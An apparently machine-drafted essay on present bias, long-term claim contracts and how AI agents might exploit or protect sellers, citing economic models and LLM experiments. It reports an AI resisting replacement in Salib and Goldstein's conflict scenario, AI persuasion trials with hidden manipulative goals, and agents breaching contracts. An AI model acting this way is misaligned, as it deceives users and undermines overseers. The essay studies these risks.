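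**Firms don't know each customer's beta.** A patient person could sign the contract meant for a present-biased person and then wait for the final payment. In the competitive three-period example, they would collect 3.22 on an income of 1, and the firm would go bankrupt if many customers did this. Firms therefore weaken the contracts they offer to more present-biased people, who end up saving too little. Not knowing how naive customers are doesn't cause this problem. An AI agent that could estimate beta from a customer's behaviour would remove this obstacle, but whether the customer gained would depend on how much competition the firm faced.

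When contracts are not exclusive, someone who expects a huge final payment would borrow against it from another firm instead of planning to consume nothing until it arrives. Firms can then no longer offer plans that would lose them money. But they can't help anyone save either, because customers can undo any commitment by borrowing elsewhere. People have to save and borrow on their own, with wrong beliefs about what they will do next.

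The table compares the outcomes in the three-period example.

| Arrangement | Consumption | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.73 |
| Exclusive contract, competing firms | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | 1.67 |
| Plan without choices | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 1.63 |
| Non-exclusive contracts | 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 | 1.59 |
| Exclusive contract that earns the firm 0.32 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.09 | 1.38 |

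Exclusivity helps the person a little if firms compete for them before they sign, but harms them much more if only one firm can offer them a contract. Lenders can get much of the effect of exclusivity by charging a fee for refinancing. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that naive people may put off looking for a better deal even without a fee.

Suppose a contract requires a person to complete a fixed amount of unpleasant work by a deadline. The firm exploits them with a plan that puts all the remaining work in the next period. They expect to finish it then, but when the time comes they do some and push the rest back again. Their choices follow the short-run discount factor, beta times delta, in every period. Take someone with ten days, a beta of 0.7 and no ordinary impatience, for whom the unpleasantness of a day's work rises with the square of effort. They would do about 25 times as much on the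 last day as on the first, and the total unpleasantness would be 87 percent higher than if they had spread the work evenly. In this respect, a contract for someone's future work is therefore more dangerous than one for their money, and a longer contract is no safer.

### When the firm sets the terms

Customers get an outcome close to the best possible plan only when firms compete or the customer can dictate terms. Gottlieb and Zhang also study a firm that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In long contracts the result is still efficient, meaning that the customer couldn't be made better off without reducing the firm's profit. However, judged by their long-run preferences, the customer ends up worse off than if they had refused the offer.

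If the person in the three-period example could have arranged the no-choice plan on their own, they would have got 1.63 by refusing the flexible contract, instead of 1.38 by accepting it. They accept because they compare their alternative with a plan they won't follow.

The proof also implies how much they lose. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the utilities they would have had without the deal, with zero meaning that they consume nothing. As the contract gets longer, their long-run utility from accepting it approaches

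u₁ + β(δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

This is exactly how their present bias led them to value the alternative on the day they signed. The firm has to match only this biased valuation, and it keeps the difference. With a beta of 0.87, the corrected average for money in Cheung and colleagues' data, the person loses 13 percent of the utility they would have got from every period after the first.

Someone whose alternative to the contract is to have everything immediately loses nothing, because beta discounts only the future. People who would otherwise have lived on a pension, a house or future earnings have the most to lose.

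Gottlieb and Zhang conclude that in this case "only distributional concerns would justify interventions". That is correct in economists' terms, but it understates the problem. We normally find efficiency reassuring in a voluntary deal because both sides also gain, but here one side loses.

### Freedom to leave and limits on fees

Gottlieb and Zhang find that letting people cancel a contract, as regulators often do, can help those with strong present bias if the contract is short. A lender will not advance money to someone who can walk away, so the person cannot borrow too much. Cancellation rights do not help in long contracts, because the loss they would prevent has already shrunk to almost nothing. They can even hurt, because firms must collect more from customers early to discourage them from leaving.

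These results assume that a person who leaves loses the payments already made but faces no further charge or effort. In reality, a naive person may sign because they expect to cancel later, then keep putting it off if cancelling takes effort today.

In a 2018 draft of the paper, Gottlieb and Zhang add that when customers can leave, a legal limit on the fee for leaving never makes them better off. If interest rates are low and people want to borrow, firms will not offer them a long contract, so the limit changes nothing. If rates are high and people want to save, the fee helps them keep saving, and limiting it reduces their savings.

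This is compatible with the case for banning large penalties, because the two arguments concern different contracts. In the credit model, borrowers pay the penalty for repaying late. The fee in the 2018 draft keeps savers from withdrawing early, as with a life insurance policy or an annuity. A regulator could sensibly restrict late-payment penalties on loans while allowing charges for early withdrawal from savings. For someone who has sold a long-term claim, the price of buying it back is closer to the loan penalty, because it makes future income harder to recover.

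### Similar contracts without present bias

A contract that charges people for taking money early does not prove that a firm is exploiting present bias. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, derive similar contracts for people whose preferences are consistent over time but whose patience varies at random. Such people learn each period how much they care about the future. They know this will change, and they follow through on their plans for each possibility.

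Suppose a person's discount factor for the next period is 0.4 three-quarters of the time and 0.9 otherwise. Offered a utility of 50 now or 100 next period, they usually take the 50, because the 100 is worth only 40 to them when they are impatient. If both options are further away, they use the average factor of 0.525, so they value the later 100 at 52.5 relative to the earlier 50 and always choose the 100. An observer would see the same reversal that present bias produces.

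In equilibrium, firms offer present-biased people a choice between patient and impatient options and give worse terms to anyone who takes the money early. In one numerical example with two levels of patience, taking the money early reduces the value of the remaining payments by 13 percent, even though everyone has correct beliefs. People accept this because they want the contract to favour them in the periods when they care most about the future.

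The consequences for regulation are very different. Chatterjee and Garrett often find that people consume too late, whereas in the credit model they repay too late and so consume too early. If people have correct beliefs about their future patience, a regulator who faces the same constraints as firms cannot improve on the contract. Part of the disagreement arises because Chatterjee and Garrett judge welfare by the patience people turn out to have, rather than by the long-run preferences of a more patient self.

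The size of the penalty can help distinguish the two explanations. When customers predict their own behaviour correctly and their patience can take many values, the terms change gradually, so a small delay brings only a small penalty. Large penalties for small delays are more consistent with customers misjudging their own behaviour, though they can also arise when patience has only a few possible levels. Asking customers when they sign which option they expect to take, and comparing their answers with what they later do, would give more direct evidence.

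## Would AI agents be patient, and what would patience earn them over decades?

A buyer can profit from the 30-year offer even when the seller has no present bias, because the two may discount the future at different rates. To someone with a yearly discount rate of r, 1,000 due in 30 years is worth 1,000/(1 + r)³⁰ today.

| Yearly discount rate | Value today of 1,000 in 30 years |
|---|---|
| 3% | 412 |
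| 5% | 231 |
| 8% | 99 |
| 12% | 33 |

If the seller discounts at 12 percent and the buyer at 3 percent, any price between 33 and 412 benefits both, and neither has made a mistake. The seller may be impatient, or may need cash to clear a debt that costs 12 percent a year. The sale creates a total gain of 379, and the price determines how they share it. At a price of 100, the seller gains 67 and the buyer gains 312.

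A buyer who pays 100 for a claim to 1,000 in 30 years earns the roughly 8 percent a year that the seller gives up. If the buyer borrowed the 100 at 3 percent, they would owe 243 when the claim came due and keep the other 757. If they used their own money and spent the 1,000 on new claims at the same price, they would have 10,000 after 60 years, while 100 saved at 3 percent would have grown to 589.

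### Do the most patient end up owning everything?

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey predicted that if some people discounted the future more than others, society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. Households in his model live forever, earn wages and save by owning capital, such as machines and buildings. In the long run, the return on capital equals the discount rate of the most patient household. If the return were higher, that household would keep saving, and the extra capital would push the return down. At that return, the other households earn too little on their savings to make waiting worthwhile, so they gradually spend what they have. The most patient household ends up with all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

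This can happen quickly. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth, earn no wages, and get the same added satisfaction from every doubling of their spending. If one discounts the future at 3 percent a year and the other at 12 percent, the more patient one owns over 92 percent of their combined wealth after 30 years.

Present bias has a similar but weaker effect. With these preferences, a present-biased person who can spend their savings at any time saves as if their discount rate were their ordinary rate divided by beta. For example, an ordinary rate of 3 percent and a beta of 0.7 are equivalent to a rate of 4.3 percent. Against a rival who discounts at 3 percent and has no present bias, this person's share of their combined wealth would fall from half to 41 percent after 30 years and 22 percent after a century. Present bias makes little difference to a single 30-year sale, but its effect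 accumulates when people repeatedly decide how much to spend.

Becker's assumptions limit how far his result applies to real economies. People die, and their heirs may be more or less patient than they were. Wages are uncertain, so even impatient people keep some savings for bad years. Governments also tax wealth and pay pensions.

Becker also assumes that nobody can borrow against future wages, which protects impatient people. A market in long-term claims would weaken that protection. At an interest rate of 3 percent, the person who discounts at 12 percent would like to cut their spending by 8 percent every year, and by year 30 would spend only 8 percent of what they spent at first. If they could sell their future wages, they could carry out this plan, and they would eventually be poorer than the wage earners in Becker's model.

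### Would an AI agent wait 30 years?

An AI agent that buys claims for a firm can wait as long as the firm's investors can. The price it can pay depends on the firm's cost of capital, the return its lenders and shareholders require. A large firm that can borrow at 3 percent for 30 years can afford to pay much more than 100 for the claim. But a firm that could earn 15 percent by building a data centre would turn down a claim that pays 8, no matter how long it could wait.

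The firm can also choose how patiently its agent bargains. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people often do best by leaving bargaining to someone less desperate to agree, and that an AI agent's preferences are easier to choose than a human negotiator's. The experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) set each agent's patience in its instructions, separately from the discount rate of the business it represents.

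The standard model of bargaining shows how much this could be worth. The two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces what a deal is worth to them. If the buyer keeps a fraction δ_B of the value per round and the seller keeps δ_S, a buyer who makes the first offer gets a share of

(1 − δ_S)/(1 − δ_B δ_S)

If both keep 90 percent per round, the buyer gets 53 percent of the 379 and pays about 213 for the claim. If the buyer's agent keeps 99 percent per round, it gets 92 percent and pays about 65. The buyer gets this lower price only if the seller believes the agent is willing to wait. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* avoided this problem by telling each agent how patient the other was.

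An AI that owned property would have other reasons to be patient. It has no natural lifespan, and almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more resources later. But it might not survive long enough to benefit from waiting. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, identifies the risk of being unable to collect a later reward as the most important source of discounting.

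Even a small yearly risk of losing a claim matters over 30 years. Suppose an AI would otherwise discount at 3 percent a year, but each year there is a 5 percent chance that someone shuts it down or seizes its property. A claim that pays 1,000 in 30 years is then worth only 88 to the AI, so it won't buy the claim for 100.

Developers also keep replacing their models with newer ones. This doesn't affect a firm's claims, since the firm still owns them. It might not matter to an AI that owned property itself either, if its successor inherited the property and shared its goals. Training gives another reason to doubt that agents would be patient, because developers mostly train them to finish tasks within hours or days, which gives them little practice at holding an asset for decades.

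Patience would matter even if only some AIs had it, because in Becker's model the most patient owners accumulate the wealth whatever the others do. The same reasoning applies to pension funds and university endowments, which already invest over decades.

### How patient are today's language models?

Language models, which power most AI agents, often choose as patiently as a careful investor would, but their patience depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

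Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *EconEvals*. They asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between 100 dollars now and a larger sum after a delay of one month to five years. They calculated the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices, which ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the models applied their five-year rates to a 30-year claim, 11 of the 16 would pay 100 for it. However, this extrapolates far beyond five years, and developers have since released several newer generations of models.

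The annual rate needed to make many models wait was highest for the shortest delay. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it was 24.8 percent for a one-month wait and 9 percent for a five-year wait. If this pattern reflects present bias, the bias is very small, with a beta of about 0.99. Fish and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the models allow for a fixed cost of waiting. In one answer, Gemini turned down 105 dollars in a month partly because an extra five dollars was not worth the trouble.

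*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's choices fit a hyperbolic discount curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose an agent values 1,000 in one year at 900 today. It would value 1,000 in 30 years at 42 if it discounted at the same rate every year, but at 231 if its discounting were hyperbolic. A hyperbolic agent would therefore pay well for distant claims, but it could also reverse its plans as people do.

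Models giving financial advice can seem more patient than any ordinary investor. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 American adults write requests for advice on saving and investing, then simulated the outcomes of following GPT-5.2's answers for life. The advice implied a yearly discount factor (delta) of 1.034. Taken literally, that delta makes a pleasure 30 years away count 2.7 times as much as the same pleasure today.

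This estimate probably overstates the model's patience. Much of its advice followed rules of thumb, such as withdrawing no more than 4 percent of savings each year in retirement. When the researchers wrote a more detailed request, the estimate fell to 0.99.

Small models can be patient but still ignore a time limit they are given. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues found that the models they tested discounted three to eight times less steeply than people. But when they asked a small Qwen model to consider only results within the next one to five years, it still chose money due in ten years about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost never made this mistake.

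Mood may also affect an agent's patience. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that several models, when steered towards sadness, did not consistently choose the later sum more often as the reward for waiting grew.

Whoever deploys a model can probably change its patience, so a firm that wants a patient buyer doesn't have to rely on the model's default behaviour. Rios-Sialer and colleagues directly altered the Qwen model's internal activity and more than tripled the odds that it would favour a long-term option. Instructions are sometimes enough. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when given prompts focused on the future. Developers may also be able to train a model to be patient, since Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language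 Models*, used further training to give a model a chosen attitude to risk.

### Should AIs be able to own property?

The law also affects how patient an AI could be. AI companies currently own their systems and may shut them down or retrain them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this could push people and advanced AIs with different goals into conflict. For example, a company will want to replace an AI that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent. The AI will resist because it cannot pursue its goals once it is gone. Each side then does best by disabling the other first, although both would prefer peace.

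Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People might, for instance, give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Each trade benefits both sides, and the prospect of many more gives them a reason not to fight. Threatening AIs with punishment instead would achieve little, because they would already expect people to shut them down. A right not to be shut down would not work either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable.

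This argument works best for patient AIs. A trading relationship that yields 1 a year forever is worth about 33 to an AI that discounts at 3 percent, but only about 8 to one that discounts at 12 percent. The patient AI has more to lose from a fight, but it would also place a higher value on winning outright and keeping everything forever. Secure property rights would also make AIs more patient by reducing the risk that they never collect. So granting these rights to prevent violence could also make AIs stronger buyers of long-term claims.

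Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that people's property could be safe even after their labour has lost all value. The other American states could seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth, but then owners everywhere would worry about being next, and the economy would suffer. AIs that owned property would have the same reason not to rob people. Assadi accepts that this protection would fail if a single AI became far more powerful than everyone else, or if AIs could coordinate well enough to take people's property while respecting each other's.

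Even if nobody steals anything, people's share of wealth could shrink. Suppose people own 90 percent of all wealth and AIs own 10 percent, and both earn 5 percent a year on their wealth. If people spend all their returns and AIs reinvest theirs, people's share falls to 68 percent after 30 years and 44 percent after 50, although they are as rich as before. Some supporters of AI rights accept such an outcome and compare people to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, many of whom stayed rich as their class lost its dominance.

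Critics doubt that property rights would keep AIs peaceful, because an AI that could gain from breaking the law undetected would still have a reason to do so. They also doubt that AIs would accumulate much wealth, because competition between many AI workers could keep their wages close to the cost of running them.

If wages stayed that low, AIs would depend more on gifts and investment returns. People would start out owning nearly everything, and AIs could legally acquire some of that wealth by buying people's long-term claims cheaply. Assadi's argument gives AIs no reason to avoid such purchases, because a voluntary sale does not threaten anyone's property rights.

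### Saving before advanced AI arrives

Expectations about AI could change the price of a 30-year claim before any AI owns property. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI will one day replace all human labour and richer households will control more of the AI labour. In the main version, a household with 10 percent more wealth controls 10 percent more AI labour.

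Every household therefore tries to own more capital before AI arrives, but since they all do this, none gets ahead. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. Lenders demand the higher rates because by lending money instead of buying capital, they give up part of their future share of AI labour.

In the model, the total amount of AI labour is fixed and all households share the beliefs of people who follow AI closely. Most people probably don't share those beliefs, so these rates are better read as an illustration than a forecast.

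Maresca also assumes that productivity will grow by 30 percent a year once this AI exists. With the preferences in the model, interest rates would then exceed 30 percent. If they stayed there for 30 years, a fixed payment of 1,000 at the end would be worth less than 1 today. A patient buyer who expected this would not pay even 33 for the claim in the 30-year offer. They would rather buy a share of someone's house or business, which could grow with the economy. That would be a much worse loss for the seller, because in this model the wealth people hold when AI arrives determines how much they benefit from it.

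### When would competition raise the price?

When buyers compete, the price depends on the second most patient one. If two buyers both discount at 3 percent, they will bid the claim up to about 412. If the next most patient buyer discounts at 5 percent, the most patient one only has to pay slightly more than 231. A price of 100 suggests that no rival will accept a return of less than about 8 percent.

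Higher prices would protect many present-biased people without changing their behaviour. The person from the first section with an ordinary discount rate of 7 percent and a beta of 0.7 sells for 100, although the claim is worth 131 by their long-run preferences. At a price of 231, they would still sell but would be better off by 100. At 412, people with that beta would sell at a loss by their long-run preferences only if their ordinary discount rates were between about 1.8 and 3 percent.

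But having many buyers doesn't guarantee competition. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent AI pricing agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also describe similar evidence from German petrol stations after they adopted pricing algorithms. Agents that buy claims might learn to keep their bids low in the same way.

Competition also helps only if sellers compare offers, and a present-biased person may take the first one that pays today. An agent could collect bids for its user, but it might misjudge what the user should accept. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models how much compensation a user should accept for a one-hour delay to an appointment. The models' answers averaged $12.20 for users in European countries and $7.50 for users in African ones. If an agent judged long-term claims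 the same way, it might settle for less when its user lived in a poorer country.

A seller who gets 412 and saves it at 3 percent will have 1,000 after 30 years, so they lose nothing by selling. But a present-biased seller may spend the cash instead.

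## What could AI agents do that human sellers and lenders cannot?

AI agents may differ from human sellers and lenders mainly in how they deal with individual customers, since patience alone does not make them a new kind of counterparty. They could work out which customers misjudge their own behaviour, approach people when they are short of money, persuade them in conversation, and manage contracts too small to be worth an employee's time. Several experiments have tested persuasion directly, but the case for the other abilities rests more on theory and on what firms already do without AI.

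### Picking out naive people

Firms often charge people different prices according to how much each person values the product, which economists call price discrimination, or personalised pricing when each person gets their own price. It can benefit some people without hurting anyone. Suppose a fund with no competitors discounts at 3 percent, so a claim to 1,000 in 30 years is worth 412 to it. Two sellers of such claims discount at 12 percent and would accept 33 each, while a third discounts at 5 percent and wants at least 231. If the fund must offer everyone the same price, it does best by offering 33 and losing the third seller. If it can tell the sellers apart, it will still pay the first two 33 but will also pay the third slightly more than 231, and nobody is worse off.

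With two patient sellers and one impatient one, the fund's best single price would be 231. Personalised pricing would then cost the impatient seller 198. So the effect of ordinary price discrimination depends on the mix of customers.

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, study firms that learn which customers misjudge their own behaviour, and prove that using this knowledge never benefits everyone. In their example, a bank charges a maintenance fee for an account and a price for each dollar overdrawn, and providing accounts costs it nothing. All customers expect to use the overdraft equally, but naive ones mistakenly overdraw an extra 2 dollars, for instance by mistiming a bill, and gain nothing from it.

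Naive customers won't pay a higher maintenance fee, because they don't expect to overdraw more than anyone else. The bank can only profit from their mistakes by raising the overdraft price. But a higher price also discourages useful overdrafts, so all customers are willing to pay less for the account. The most profitable price per dollar overdrawn, in dollars, is twice the share of naive customers. If half are naive, the bank charges 1 dollar per dollar overdrawn. If it can tell customers apart, it charges naive ones 2 dollars and the others nothing.

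The table shows the results when half the customers are naive. Customers' gains are in dollars, compared with having no account.

| | Same offer for everyone | Separate offers |
|---|---|---|
| One bank: sophisticated customer's gain | 0 | 0 |
| One bank: naive customer's gain | −2 | −4 |
| One bank: average profit per customer | 5.50 | 6 |
| Competing banks: sophisticated customer's gain | 5.50 | 5 |
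| Competing banks: naive customer's gain | 3.50 | 3 |
| Competing banks: average profit per customer | 0 | 0 |

With only one bank, making separate offers to naive and sophisticated customers doubles the naive customers' loss. If banks compete, both groups lose and the banks gain nothing. Sophisticated customers lose because banks had been using the income from naive customers' mistakes to make everyone's account cheaper.

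Perfect knowledge of who is naive affects total welfare differently in different markets. In the model of mobile phone plans, it raises welfare because firms stop charging sophisticated customers fees that lead them to give up useful calls. In credit markets, it usually lowers welfare. As in the earlier credit model, naive borrowers wrongly expect to repay early and avoid interest. Larger loans bring in more of this unexpected interest, so lenders lend too much.

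Suppose a loan of b is worth 20√b to the borrower, so the ideal loan is 100, and naive borrowers have a beta of 0.7. If half of borrowers are naive and lenders can't tell which, everyone borrows 162. If lenders can tell, sophisticated people borrow 100 and naive people borrow 306. The average loss per person from overborrowing then rises from about 7 to 28, because each extra unit borrowed does more harm than the last.

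A buyer of long-term claims could use the same knowledge. Suppose it offers sellers the right to buy back their claim next year. A seller who uses the right gains 50, and the buyer loses 50. Sellers who think they are 70 percent likely to use it will accept 35 less in cash today. If their true chance is 50 percent, the buyer makes 10 on average. If an agent can find sellers whose true chance is only 10 percent, the buyer makes 30 on average.

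Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledge that direct evidence of firms doing this is limited. They cite research showing that lenders aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at less sophisticated people. Card companies also sent less educated people offers with low introductory rates but high late fees. These firms relied on crude signs of naivety. An AI agent that talks to each customer would have more evidence to use, such as how complex the customer's words are, which Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest may be correlated with naivety.

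That suggestion is still a conjecture, and naivety can be hard to measure, as it was in the Mexican pawnshop experiment. But a firm doesn't need to understand a customer's psychology if it can learn from its records which kinds of customer end up paying penalties. Asking people for permission to use their data may not help much. In further work, Heidhues and Kőszegi find that naive people agree too readily because they don't realise how the firm will use their data.

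### Offers timed to moments of need

A temporary shortage of money can make someone accept a much lower price for a long-term claim. Suppose a person who normally discounts at 5 percent, and so values the claim at 231, needs 100 for this week's rent. A buyer may get the claim for 100 this week but would have to pay at least 231 a month later. The sale costs the person 131, while two successive payday loans at the usual 15 dollars per 100 would cost only 30 if the person could repay after a month.

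Pawnbrokers and payday lenders already profit when people are short of money, but they mostly wait for customers to come to them. An agent that could see someone's bank balance, pay dates or messages could make its offer on the day the rent is due. It could also pay within seconds, which matters because people in the Kenyan experiment showed more present bias when they could get the money immediately.

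How much this would hurt people depends on who has the data. If several buyers notice the same shortage, they may bid against each other and pay a fair price when the person most needs cash. The risk is greater if only one firm can see the shortage, as the person's own bank might. All this is inference from how people value money and what existing lenders do. In the AI persuasion experiments below, researchers decided when people received an offer, so they didn't test how well an agent can choose the moment.

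### Persuasion

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 233 people, 116 of whom made financial decisions. These participants considered three purchases for an imaginary customer with a fixed budget: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss supplement and clothes from an online shop. Each purchase had four options. One suited the customer best, and the others were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but continuing subscription fees.

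Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant. A second group's assistant had a hidden goal of steering them towards a particular harmful option, and a third group's had the same goal and a list of manipulative tactics, such as creating false urgency. The table shows how participants' favourite options changed, as a share of all financial decisions.

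| Assistant | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |

The first column includes people who switched from one harmful option to another. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, and 13 to 29 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when asked for their general impressions.

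For the clothes purchase, the hidden goal was to sell a subscription costing 10 dollars a month for at least three months. Of the three purchases, this is the closest to a deal that is attractive today and expensive later. But the results pool all the purchases, and participants risked none of their own money. People without a job seemed more likely to move towards harmful options, although this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters for offers timed to reach people in hardship.

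*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular eBook readers chose a book to keep from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". When a search engine listed these books near the top, 22.4 percent of people picked one, about the rate expected by chance. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to pick one, 61.2 percent did. A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first had little effect, so the persuasion mattered more than the chat format.

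A warning and a clear "Sponsored" label reduced the share only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. With instructions to hide its intentions, the chatbot was less persuasive, with a share of 40.7 percent, but only 15 percent of people noticed any bias.

These results may overstate how easily an agent could sell something important. About two-thirds of participants gave up their chosen book when Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead, so most didn't care much which book they got. People probably think harder before selling part of their house. The sponsored books were also selected at random, so participants who chose one didn't necessarily get a worse book.

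Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial part, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either talked to the model, which promoted one of the funds, or read cards that favoured one. People who talked to the model more often switched to favouring the other fund, and were more likely to stake a small cash bonus on their final choice. The model was less effective on health supplements.

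In the financial part, telling the model to use manipulative tactics did not make people change sides significantly more often than giving it a hidden goal and telling it not to deceive anyone. Sabour and colleagues found similar results. A firm may therefore get most of the effect by giving its agent a sales target, without telling it to manipulate customers.

Neither financial trial compared AI with a human salesperson. Akbulut and colleagues cite other research in which AI models persuaded people better than humans who were paid to persuade. They also report mixed findings on whether tailoring messages to each person helps much. An agent's clearest advantage over a human seller may be that it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

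### Contracts too small for human staff

Every long-term contract has costs that barely depend on its size. Someone has to find the seller, agree terms, keep track of the claim and collect the money. A fund that discounts at 3 percent gains 312, before these costs, by buying the claim to 1,000 for 100. If handling the contract costs 500 in today's money, the purchase loses money, and at a price of one tenth of the claim, only claims above about 1,600 are worth buying. If an agent cuts the cost to 5, the fund can profit from claims as small as about 16.

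A person could then sell hundreds of tiny claims over several years, each for the price of a coffee. Present bias matters little in a single 30-year sale, but it could affect every one of these small decisions. Gottlieb and Zhang's finding that the harm disappears in long contracts would not apply, because it requires a single exclusive contract.

Claims about how far costs will fall still rest more on speculation than measurement. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* predicts that automation will let firms bargain with suppliers they could never afford to deal with individually, but that an agent's systematic errors would spread across all those deals. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) cites economists who think agents could sharply reduce the cost of tailoring agreements to each pair of parties.

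Some evidence comes from *Project Deal*, a small market that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran for its staff. Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Few people would pay a human negotiator to handle sales that small.

Wyse and colleagues tested automatic enforcement in a board game where two language models had to trade coloured chips to reach a goal. Before playing, the models could negotiate a contract about which moves each would supply chips for. In one version, another model read their conversation before each move, decided whether the contract covered that move, and transferred the chips if it did. The players achieved more together with contracts than with ordinary trading. But enforcing a claim on someone's earnings in 2056 is much harder, because it may require tracing the person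 and going to court.

### How well do agents negotiate and keep their promises?

Cheap contracts are only useful if agents negotiate them well. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant test, an August 2026 benchmark. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played customers and caterers who negotiated deliveries and payments over 11 weeks. In the harder versions, ingredient prices varied, food spoiled and deliveries went missing.

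The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When the future was predictable, their contracts were fairly efficient. In one of the two most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that gradually lowered its demands did better. Unless researchers prompted them, the agents also left out clauses on what would happen if something went wrong. This is a serious weakness in a 30-year contract, since much can change in that time.

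Sajja and colleagues then gave the agents ready-made contracts, with partners who kept to them for as long as the agent did. As customers, GPT-5.6 Sol agents broke the contract in 90 percent of games, typically by withholding the last payment once they had all the food. As caterers, the three models broke it in 16 to 42 percent of games. Making the contracts easier to fulfil hardly reduced these breaches.

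Breaking a contract ended the partner's cooperation, and some contracts reduced the next payment after a missed delivery. But the agents faced no court and no loss of reputation, and the researchers had told them to maximise their own gain. Breaches fell to between 3 and 13 percent when the researchers also told the agents either not to break the contract first or that they would deal with the same partner again. A firm could therefore prevent most breaches, but might earn less by doing so.

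Someone who sells a claim for immediate cash faces little risk from such breaches, because the buyer has already paid. The risk is greater if the buyer owes the seller something later, such as further instalments or the right to buy the claim back. An agent that stopped paying after securing the claim would be doing what the customers in the simulation did.

### When one side has the better agent

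Project Deal also tested what happens when people have agents of unequal strength. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 employees took part for a week in December 2025, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for them without further help.

ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* explains that Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus got better deals, and those with Haiku did not realise they were losing out.

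These were cheap goods traded between colleagues, but *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found something similar when agents bargained over 100 real products, including cars and property. Differences in capability affected who got the better deal. In a sale of a 30-year claim, the seller and buyer might be bargaining over any price from 33 to 412. The seller could get a poor price without either side breaking a rule or lying.

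It is unclear whether any AI agent has bought or sold long-term claims at scale. None of these experiments involved one, and a fund that used agents to find sellers would have little reason to publicise it.

### An agent on the person's side

People could use AI agents to defend themselves. A user's agent could ask several buyers for bids and calculate the yearly return the user would give up by accepting each one. It could also forecast whether the user would follow through on a plan to buy the claim back next year.

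Sabour and colleagues' trial gives some support for using an agent to compare offers. With a neutral assistant, people rated the best option highest at the end of about 48 percent of decisions, compared with 15 or 16 percent when the assistant had a hidden goal. But even with the neutral assistant, people moved to harmful options almost as often as to the best one. The trial had no group without an assistant, so it cannot show how much the neutral one helped.

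The evidence that agents could forecast people's behavior is indirect. In studies, inexperienced payday borrowers and pawnshop customers were too optimistic about what they would do, and an agent could correct such errors just by reporting what happened to earlier customers. Predicting what one person will do is harder, and these studies do not show that an agent can do it. The firm's agent would have an advantage because it could learn from thousands of people who signed the same contract, while a user's agent might have data only on its user.

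Even an accurate forecast might not change the person's mind, since most pawnshop customers turned down a cheaper repayment plan. Users also shape what their agents do. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them. Results varied more than when people negotiated directly, which suggests that differences between people carried over into their instructions. A present-biased person might tell their agent to get as much cash as possible by tonight, and an obedient agent would do so.

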